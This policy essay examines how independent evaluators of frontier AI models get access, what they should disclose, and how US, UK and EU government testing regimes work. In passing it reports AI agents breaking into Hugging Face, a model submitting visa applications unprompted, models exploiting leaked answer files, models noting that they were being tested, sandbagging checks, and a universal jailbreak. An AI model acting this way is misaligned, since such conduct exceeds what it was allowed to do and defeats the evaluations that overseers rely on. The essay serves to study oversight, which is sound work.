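Disclosing a restriction to readers is a weaker requirement than removing it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed OpenAI's approval right, so it seems to meet this part of the standard even though OpenAI could have blocked the report. Still, the requirement is not trivial, because an evaluator bound by OpenAI's sample contract would need OpenAI's permission to meet it.

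### Cost, leaks and a shortage of evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A large developer could afford these audits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost such a developer less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

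Staff time and delay may be harder to accept. Company staff have to set up and supervise the access, and a four-week test can hold up a release. The model may also change so much during those weeks that the evaluator tests a version the public never uses. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard protocols to save time on negotiation and appointing one employee to coordinate the test. Both ideas sound sensible, but neither would shorten the test itself.

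Deeper access also gives an evaluator more to leak or misuse. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator that works with several developers might unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that the weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through an API, and that temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms already protect secrets in other industries. They conclude that such measures can "likely" manage the risk, but they are reasoning by analogy and have no record of how often AI evaluators leak.

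METR's experience gives some reason for caution. By February 2026, its controls had helped it earn a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's security at one point in time. Both of its security incidents happened later that year.

Secrecy also limits what evaluators can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* quotes a policy under which staff should not comment on AI developers based on non-public information. Outside official communications, they should avoid even saying that no developer is close to being able to do a particular task. An evaluator with deep access therefore speaks less freely day to day than an outsider with none, which makes its right to publish official reports more important.

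People who can do this work are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time. It puts METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold.

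To find more auditors, the study suggests training academics, accrediting individuals and firms, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. It says these steps could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but evaluators could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest. It also warns that if demand grows faster than the supply of good auditors, some auditors will cut corners.

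### Depending on goodwill

An evaluator that upsets a developer may not get to test the developer's next model. A reader made this point about METR and Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The reader praised the investigators but argued that their access to future incidents, and their free tokens, depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. The comment gives no evidence that the investigators softened anything. METR's own admission that such concerns influenced its four-company pilot is better evidence of the problem.

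One response is to change who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on any single client, though it would still depend on the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers this kind of levy alongside payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, but finds too little evidence to recommend any of them.

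Evaluators disagree about which funding is safe to accept. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, which METR refuses. Brundage presents these donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may well be right, but readers of an AVERI assessment would still want to know who the donors were and where they worked.

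None of these funding plans guarantees access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contracts to guarantee it, and says auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. But readers can only take a refusal into account if they hear about it, and the terms of the four-company pilot did not guarantee that they would.

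## The case for evaluators opening their methods

An evaluator's work can be as hard to check as a developer's. If an evaluator announces that a model solved 30% of a set of private tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the tasks were fair or how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to solve them. Supporters of openness therefore want evaluators to disclose their methods to the developer and the public, with only a short list of exceptions.

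Open methods matter more in AI than in a mature field because AI evaluation methods are still unsettled. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no established way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. If evaluators published only their verdicts, other researchers would struggle to find out which methods work, and Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop from opaque judgments.

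### What government evaluators agreed

UK AISI and its American counterpart belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had agreed by February 2026 that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but had not agreed on what evaluators should withhold. In July, the network published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

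Much of the guide covers record-keeping. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start. Whenever they change a prompt or setting, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also keep full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers.

If an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best score, that score will probably be too high, because some of the winning prompt's advantage will be luck with those particular questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Evaluators should document the split, because a reader can't detect the mistake from the score alone.

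The network also wants evaluators to report their uncertainty and any cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested. Evaluators should document whether the model's safeguards were on and how they tried to get around them.

The guide's only reason for secrecy is that private questions or answers reduce the risk of contamination. But it covers only automated tests, mostly of ability, that evaluators take from elsewhere. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, where publishing the method can do the most harm. It also often tells evaluators to "document" something without specifying who should see the document, so an evaluator could follow much of its advice and publish very little.

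### Three exceptions

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's essay *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which ISED published on July 8, 2026, addresses what to withhold. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as "a case for maximum transparency". The essay is one member's view, which the network has not adopted.

At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The limits include statistical uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. If the evaluator also listed which questions each model got right, readers could compare the models question by question, which is usually more precise.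 The evaluator would only have to publish question numbers.

ISED makes exceptions for hazardous datasets, attack methods and test items, but in each case it wants the evaluator to disclose something else instead.

A dataset about weapons or cyberattacks may contain the instructions that the evaluator hopes a model will not give. The evaluator should describe how it built and checked the dataset, perhaps with some synthetic examples, and share the real questions only with vetted recipients who need them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, suggests that a third party can attest to details that are too dangerous to publish. Readers would then have to trust the third party rather than the evaluator or the developer.

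Evaluators can share attack methods securely with people who can act on them, such as the developer or a government institute. The public should get a general description that doesn't let attackers infer the technique.

ISED proposes publishing some test items and withholding the rest. If a model does much better on the published items, contamination is a likely explanation. Withholding only a few items wouldn't achieve much, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training data. Evaluators still disagree about how many to withhold.

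In biology, developers start from the opposite default. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into tiers for the public, for trusted experts only, and for material that should stay private. Information moves to a wider audience only when confidence is high that sharing it is safe. The evaluator therefore has to justify publishing a detail, whereas under ISED's default it has to justify withholding one. The two approaches may not differ much in practice for dangerous biology, since ISED also wants to keep anything useful to malicious actors out of public reports. But there is little reason to apply the Forum's default to tests of, for example, ordinary programming.

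### What goes wrong when a report leaves something out

In May 2026 OpenAI listed six things that evaluation reports should include. As a developer, it has an interest in how evaluators describe its models, but each item also protects readers from a particular mistake.

An evaluator should first disclose the claim its test is meant to support. It might want to estimate the best a model can do, compare several models or find out whether safeguards hold. A fair comparison may require the same harness for every model, while an estimate of one model's best performance requires the harness that best suits that model. If the evaluator doesn't state its aim, readers may mistake a score from a comparison for the limit of what the model can do.

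Readers also need to know what the tasks ask for. A "biology" test might ask for textbook facts or for help with a failed experiment, and the second is much better evidence of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. Comparisons with people can be just as vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of developers who report that a model scored above the human average without saying how expert the humans were.

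OpenAI also wants a full description of the tested system, not just the model's name. If a model does badly on a hacking test with its safeguards on, the safeguards may be the reason, so readers learn little from the score about what someone who stole the model's weights could do. SecureBio tests pre-release models as close to their deployed configuration as possible, including their tools and reasoning settings. This is a sensible way to predict what ordinary users will get, but not what a thief would.

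If evaluators don't disclose the budget, readers can misjudge how serious a low success rate is. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at an attack, and each attempt costs $5. An attacker who can recognise success would pay about $250 on average for a successful attack, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting this expected cost. If performance is still improving at the largest budget evaluators can test, they should describe the score as a lower bound.

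If a report doesn't describe how the evaluator elicited the model's abilities, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator stopped after one prompt. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex. This gives readers a common reference point and leaves evaluators free to build a better setup.

The last item is validity checks, which cover cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and sandbagging. For example, Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models. But Argon also remarked significantly more often that it was being tested, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. A reader who saw only the lower rate would have trusted it too much.

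OpenAI makes all this "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It doesn't say whose confidentiality counts or who decides, so this exception could be much wider than ISED's three. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is still a broad category, but the developer would have to name its reason.

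OpenAI's list also has no entry for who funded the evaluator or whether the developer could block the report. Other templates address this. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, has headings for the auditor's identity, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a timeline showing which audiences received the results and when, and covers tests the evaluator ran but did not report.

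### What the developer needs before publication

The developer needs some information before the public does. For example, it needs to see a draft so that it can correct mistakes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's comments led METR to clarify some wording and improve part of its methodology. METR did not change its conclusions, and Anthropic did not use its right to redact or veto the review.

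The developer also needs evidence about broken tasks. A task may have a wrong answer key, a missing file or a scoring rule that penalises good solutions, and the developer's engineers may be the first to notice. They usually have to see the task and the model's transcript to confirm the fault. The evaluator can't treat a task as secret once the developer has seen it, so the evaluator should show only the disputed tasks and retire them afterwards.

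Developers have more reason to look for faults when a score embarrasses them. In a dangerous-capability test, they might scrutinise the model's successes and ignore its failures. The evaluator should therefore check both, and if it drops a task, it should do so for every model it compares. It should also investigate when its scores differ a lot from the developer's. The network warns that a provider can accidentally serve a degraded version of a model, in which case the tasks may be fine.

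Dangerous findings are more urgent than corrections. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs the full method before attackers can learn of the weakness from the report. If the model is unreleased, the developer can also delay the launch. The evaluator should set a deadline when it gives this warning, because otherwise the developer could postpone the report indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

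Finally, the developer needs to know who funds the evaluator and what other interests its staff have, preferably before granting access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but a developer also has reason to worry about evaluators funded by its competitors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded assessor in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has that stake, the AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though he doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

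Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's employment question, which asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR answered no for its October assessment of Anthropic, although one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks anyway. A less forthcoming evaluator could have left them out, since no specific question on the checklist covers them.

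### Tuning to the test and disputing the score

Opening the method could make it easier for a developer to game the test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. ISED acknowledges this danger and wants evaluation methods to develop faster than developers can optimise for them. The network adds that training on a benchmark's format, not just its questions, may raise scores. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

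Openness also gives developers more to dispute. A company with a bad result can object to the harness, the graders or the wording of a question, and a small nonprofit evaluator may not have the staff to answer every complaint.

The standard reply is that an evaluator can describe its method without releasing the test items, much as an exam board publishes a syllabus but keeps the questions secret. This works fairly well for tests of ability. If a developer learns that a test covers diagnosing failed experiments and trains its model to do that, the model will probably get better at it. Some of the improvement may only reflect familiarity with the format, but the rest is real ability, which the evaluator should want to measure.

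The reply is weaker for tests of behaviour. Suppose an evaluator leaves an answer key within a model's reach to see whether it cheats, and then publishes the set-up. A developer could train its next model to ignore answer keys in similar situations, and that model might still cheat in others. The evaluator can delay publication until the test is over and invent a new scenario for the next model. But inventing scenarios takes time, and results from different scenarios are harder to compare.

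Evaluators can prevent some disputes by fixing the scoring rules in advance. The network describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that the evaluator documents its planned experiments, drafts the report and gets both approved before setting up the model. If METR had committed to one rule for counting cheated runs before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had a clear headline estimate, though readers would still have needed the other two estimates to see how much depended on the rule. A developer can object to a preregistered rule, but neither side can quietly replace it after seeing the score.

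### A specimen disclosure sheet

The sheet below is for an invented hacking test of an invented model. It combines OpenAI's six items with ISED's exceptions and adds lines on funding and publication terms. The last line is based on METR's redaction statements. The developer and governments can also see lines marked "Public".

| Line | Entry | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Estimates the best that Model K can do at breaking into small company networks. Does not compare it with other models. | Public |
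| Task content | Six security professionals wrote 200 private tasks. Two synthetic examples are attached. | Public |
| Full task files | Available on a secure server to vetted staff. | Government |
| System | Final checkpoint, highest reasoning setting, command line but no internet, safeguards off. | Public |
| Budget | One attempt per task, at about $40 each. | Public |
| Elicitation | 5 tasks for exploration, 144 for tuning and 51 for the final score. We tried 12 harness settings. | Public |
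| Result | 15 successes in 50 valid tasks (30%; 95% confidence interval 19–44%), or about $133 per success. A larger budget might raise the score. | Public |
| Validity checks | In two more tasks the model found a leaked answer file. We counted both as failures. It mentioned being tested in six transcripts. | Public |
| Broken task | One of the 51 final tasks lacked a necessary file. We excluded it, and attach the task and transcript. | Developer |
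| Attack method | A prompt that got past the safeguards in a separate test. Sent 30 days before publication. | Developer and government |
| Draft review | The developer had ten days to report errors. We corrected two settings and changed no conclusions. | Public |
| Funding and conflicts | A foundation paid for the work, and the developer supplied free tokens. One tester left a competitor 14 months ago. | Developer before access; public with the report |
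| Publication terms | The developer could redact trade secrets but not block the report. It removed one harness detail, which did not affect our findings. | Public |

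## The case for disclosure to governments, by agreement or by law

A developer may refuse to show a nonprofit how its safeguards work, and an evaluator may refuse to show a developer a test that contains instructions for making a weapon, but either might be willing to show a government. Supporters of disclosure to governments want a government body to receive the information that is unsafe to share more widely, and some want that body to have the power to demand it.

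Governments have more practice than nonprofits at guarding secrets. Officials with security clearances can read files in secure rooms, and leaking classified material is usually a crime. Governments have had serious leaks, so a developer still takes a risk by sharing information with them. But a government agency is unlikely to pass a company's methods to a competitor by accident, which is a worry with a private evaluator that works for several developers.

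Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is accurate requires knowing a good deal about how to build one, and much of that knowledge is classified. The same is true of attacks on military networks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for the American government's classified tests of AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

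A government can make disclosure compulsory. METR can see only what a developer agrees to show it, while a regulator with legal powers can fine a company that lies or refuses to answer. OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, rather than companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder suspects that this reflects business interests as well as genuine concern, since mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

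No government body has all of these advantages yet. American agencies can draw on classified knowledge, but officially they can only ask for access. The European Commission can demand access, but it has no equivalent of the NSA. UK AISI has a large technical staff but still depends on developers' consent.

### The American testing agreements

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying at the time that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

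OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute since the Biden years. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are voluntary, and Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warns that even matching UK AISI's funding might not give the agency the authority to do its job.

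CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration changed its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher in April 2026, and The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported the departure of Chris Fall. This turnover matters more because the agency's access rests on agreements and working relationships rather than a statute.

In June 2026 the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its findings, according to The Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo, citing the Journal, wrote that CAISI would probably continue to test models internally and work with other agencies but might not be able to share results with the public. Gizmodo did not independently confirm the Journal's report, and the White House and CAISI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

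If the report is right, developers and officials could still learn what CAISI found, but the public and other evaluators could not. CAISI had previously published evaluations, including one that found shortcomings and risks in DeepSeek's models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited that one in a letter defending the agency. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, argues that more research by CAISI's experts would help American developers of both models and benchmarks. But benchmark developers can't learn much from research that stays inside the government.

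### The June order and the unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government early access to their models. Selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, would also get access before the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order makes all of this voluntary and explicitly states that it is not intended to create a licensing system.

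The order also sets up a classified benchmark of hacking ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers to hand over those models for up to 30 days before the trusted partners receive them.

Within weeks the government had gone beyond encouragement. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

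In a memo reported by KEYT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term model. A White House official said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this statement with the weeks of negotiation that Anthropic needed to get its models back on the market. After those negotiations, other developers would have had good reason to treat a government request as almost an order.

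The White House completed its framework for these reviews by the August 1 deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, says the tests assess how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials went through the text with invited companies on August 4, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

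Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would take part. The government encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release.

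Some of these terms compare well with what private evaluators get. Thirty days is about 21 working days, so a full review would last roughly as long as Charnock and colleagues' minimum for their first two access levels. The access logs and secure storage address developers' fear of leaks, and a near-final version is better to test than an early checkpoint.

But the reported terms cover only how the model is handled. Axios' account doesn't mention whether developers must also supply chains of thought, helpful-only versions or the results of their internal tests, or whether the government will tell them what it finds. Without those materials, even 30 days might not be enough.

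The companies under review also helped to write the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), although a White House official said that the administration was talking to "many more". Consulting developers was sensible because they know a lot about how to test their models, but their competitors couldn't read the result. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules.

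### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit critical of the administration, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the complete text within 20 business days. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on.

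Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The group sued four agencies on September 1. TechRadar reports that the suit seeks the contracts behind the scheme and an order to stop the agencies from withholding unclassified records, and that the White House has defended some of the secrecy around the evaluation as legitimate.

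The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has a good argument for hiding its test questions and probably the exact level of hacking ability that counts as dangerous. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. A list of participating companies seems much less likely to help anyone cheat on the test or attack a computer. The government could also safely tell evaluators and developers how long a review can last, which information it asks for and who decides the outcome.

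### Britain's access through Washington

UK AISI relies on American developers' permission to test their models. Its tests can produce valuable results, such as the universal jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5, but its access is not guaranteed. On September 25, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the institute.

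By then the American government had become involved. On September 24 Politico reported, citing a senior administration official and another source, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over. The Reuters version, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), said the request was meant to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

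There is a real security argument for delaying wider access to a model that can find flaws in American computer systems. Officials may want to fix those flaws before more people use the model, including people in allied governments. But a delay could leave British testers with little time. They had only seven days with an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and would have had none if Anthropic had released the model as soon as a separate American review ended.

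The White House dropped the request within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on October 11, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters about either report, so the public evidence consists of two newspapers' accounts, which are consistent with each other and were repeated by other outlets. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation. A treaty or a British law could make the institute's access less dependent on Washington, though neither would be easy to enforce against a company that kept an unreleased model in the United States.

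### What the law requires

So far, most of this is voluntary, at least on paper. The table separates legal duties from commitments and proposals.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What developers disclose | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Information on request, and access to a model if the Commission evaluates it | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Commitment by the companies that signed | Safety reports on each model; access and information for evaluators | Commission and evaluators |
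| California's SB 53 | Binding | Safety policies, pre-release reports, serious incidents and internal risks | Partly the public, partly the state |
| Illinois audit law | Binding duty to have audits from 2028 | Evidence for an independent audit | Auditor |
| CAISI agreements and the June order | Voluntary | Early access to models | US agencies |
| White House incident reporting | Officials call it mandatory but have announced no penalties | Security incidents | White House task force |
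| Federal bills | Proposals | Varies, up to hosting government evaluators inside the company | A new regulator |

The EU Code of Practice (2025) sets out the most detailed official terms on what an evaluator should receive. The European Commission published it to help developers comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks.

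Developers that sign the chapter promise to give evaluators, whether employees or outsiders, adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Information can include the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time. Developers and evaluators can still dispute what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean, but an evaluator can at least point to a text the developer has signed.

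The Code also calls for outside evaluation before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important if evaluators remain scarce.

After release, signatories should give some independent evaluators free access for research on systemic risks. They must not train on those evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without permission, and they can't normally delay or block the evaluators' publications for more than 30 business days. This limit is a large improvement on OpenAI's sample contract, which sets no deadline for approval, but it covers only evaluators given this post-release access.

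By the time a signatory releases a model, it should normally have given the Commission's AI Office an unredacted report on the model's risks, including any available reports by outside evaluators that confidentiality agreements allow it to share. The public gets a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

No company has to sign the Code, and Meta refused when it came out in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but must find another way to show that it does.

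**The Commission's own powers** come from the Act and apply to both signatories and non-signatories. The Commission can demand information from a developer. If the information isn't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

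The Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which could mean almost any kind of access. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules to settle what the phrase covers. The rules would let the Commission demand a model's weights, inspect the computers that run the model and receive every level of access that the developer's own employees have. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets a similar level of employee access as a long-term goal for private auditors.

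The draft would also let the Commission require a developer to turn off any logging that could track the evaluation. Private evaluators have generally had to trust the developer about logging. A promise not to look at the logs would still be hard to check, but breaking it would now carry a legal risk.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports both provisions on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. But he finds gaps in the draft. It sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so the Commission would decide case by case. It doesn't clearly entitle the Commission to a version of the model without safeguards. It also doesn't provide for publishing the results, and Uuk wants the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation with legitimate trade secrets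 removed.

He also objects to the draft's test of whether an appointed expert is independent. The test covers ties to developers over the previous 12 months, mainly ownership, staff, shared resources and contracts, but leaves out research funding, free computing and seats on advisory boards. Experts would not have to declare their conflicts of interest. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency considers employment in the drug industry over the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare interests from the previous five years.

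Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint, since many of the people who understand these models have worked for their developers. Uuk therefore proposes ignoring past ties until August 2028 but banning current ones from the start. After that date, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous year would disqualify an expert. He would also bar experts from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after an evaluation, so that they don't write a favourable report in the hope of being hired. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the 12-month bar could put off good candidates.

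**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires less. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety policies, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risks and report how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a developer to let anyone test its model, so one that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

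Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California exempts these reports and summaries from its public records law.

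California's SB 53 lets a large developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security and cybersecurity. But the developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate the right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions.

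**Federal law** has no comparable requirements, though officials sometimes talk as if it did. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force then announced that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents. The announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A company that needs the government's goodwill will probably report anyway, but its wish to keep that goodwill could be a poor guide to what counts as an incident.

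The administration has also obtained a voluntary agreement from six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. If it does, developers would again help decide what they must disclose.

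Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

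Another proposal would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, which no test of a finished model would reveal. It comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Anthropic redacted evidence on this subject from METR's October assessment. A government could receive that evidence without passing it to competitors, so this is one of the best cases for disclosure to a state body.

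### When nobody else can see the results

If an agency announces that a model is safe but keeps the evidence secret, the public has to trust the agency just as it would otherwise have to trust the developer. Officials can make the same mistakes as anyone else, such as using a poor harness or failing to notice contamination, and outsiders can't correct them. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an agency has enough skilled staff. The Brennan Center points out that CISA, one of the three agencies behind the American tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

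The Federation of American Scientists proposes that independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, examine the standards and tests, so that no secrets go beyond the government and these centres. The centres already have secure facilities and relevant experience, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

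This should catch some technical errors, but it wouldn't make the assessors independent of the government, since the Defense Department would choose them and already has contracts with them. Publishing a summary, as Uuk proposes for Europe, would also give the public something to examine. An agency could report which kinds of ability it tested, how much time it had and how uncertain it was without revealing its test questions.

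### Political pressure on the evaluator

Politicians who want a particular company to succeed or fail can also pressure a government agency. Protect Democracy accuses the Trump administration of using its regulatory powers to pit companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. If the accusation is fair, a developer that tells the government about an embarrassing incident may be giving officials information they will use against it.

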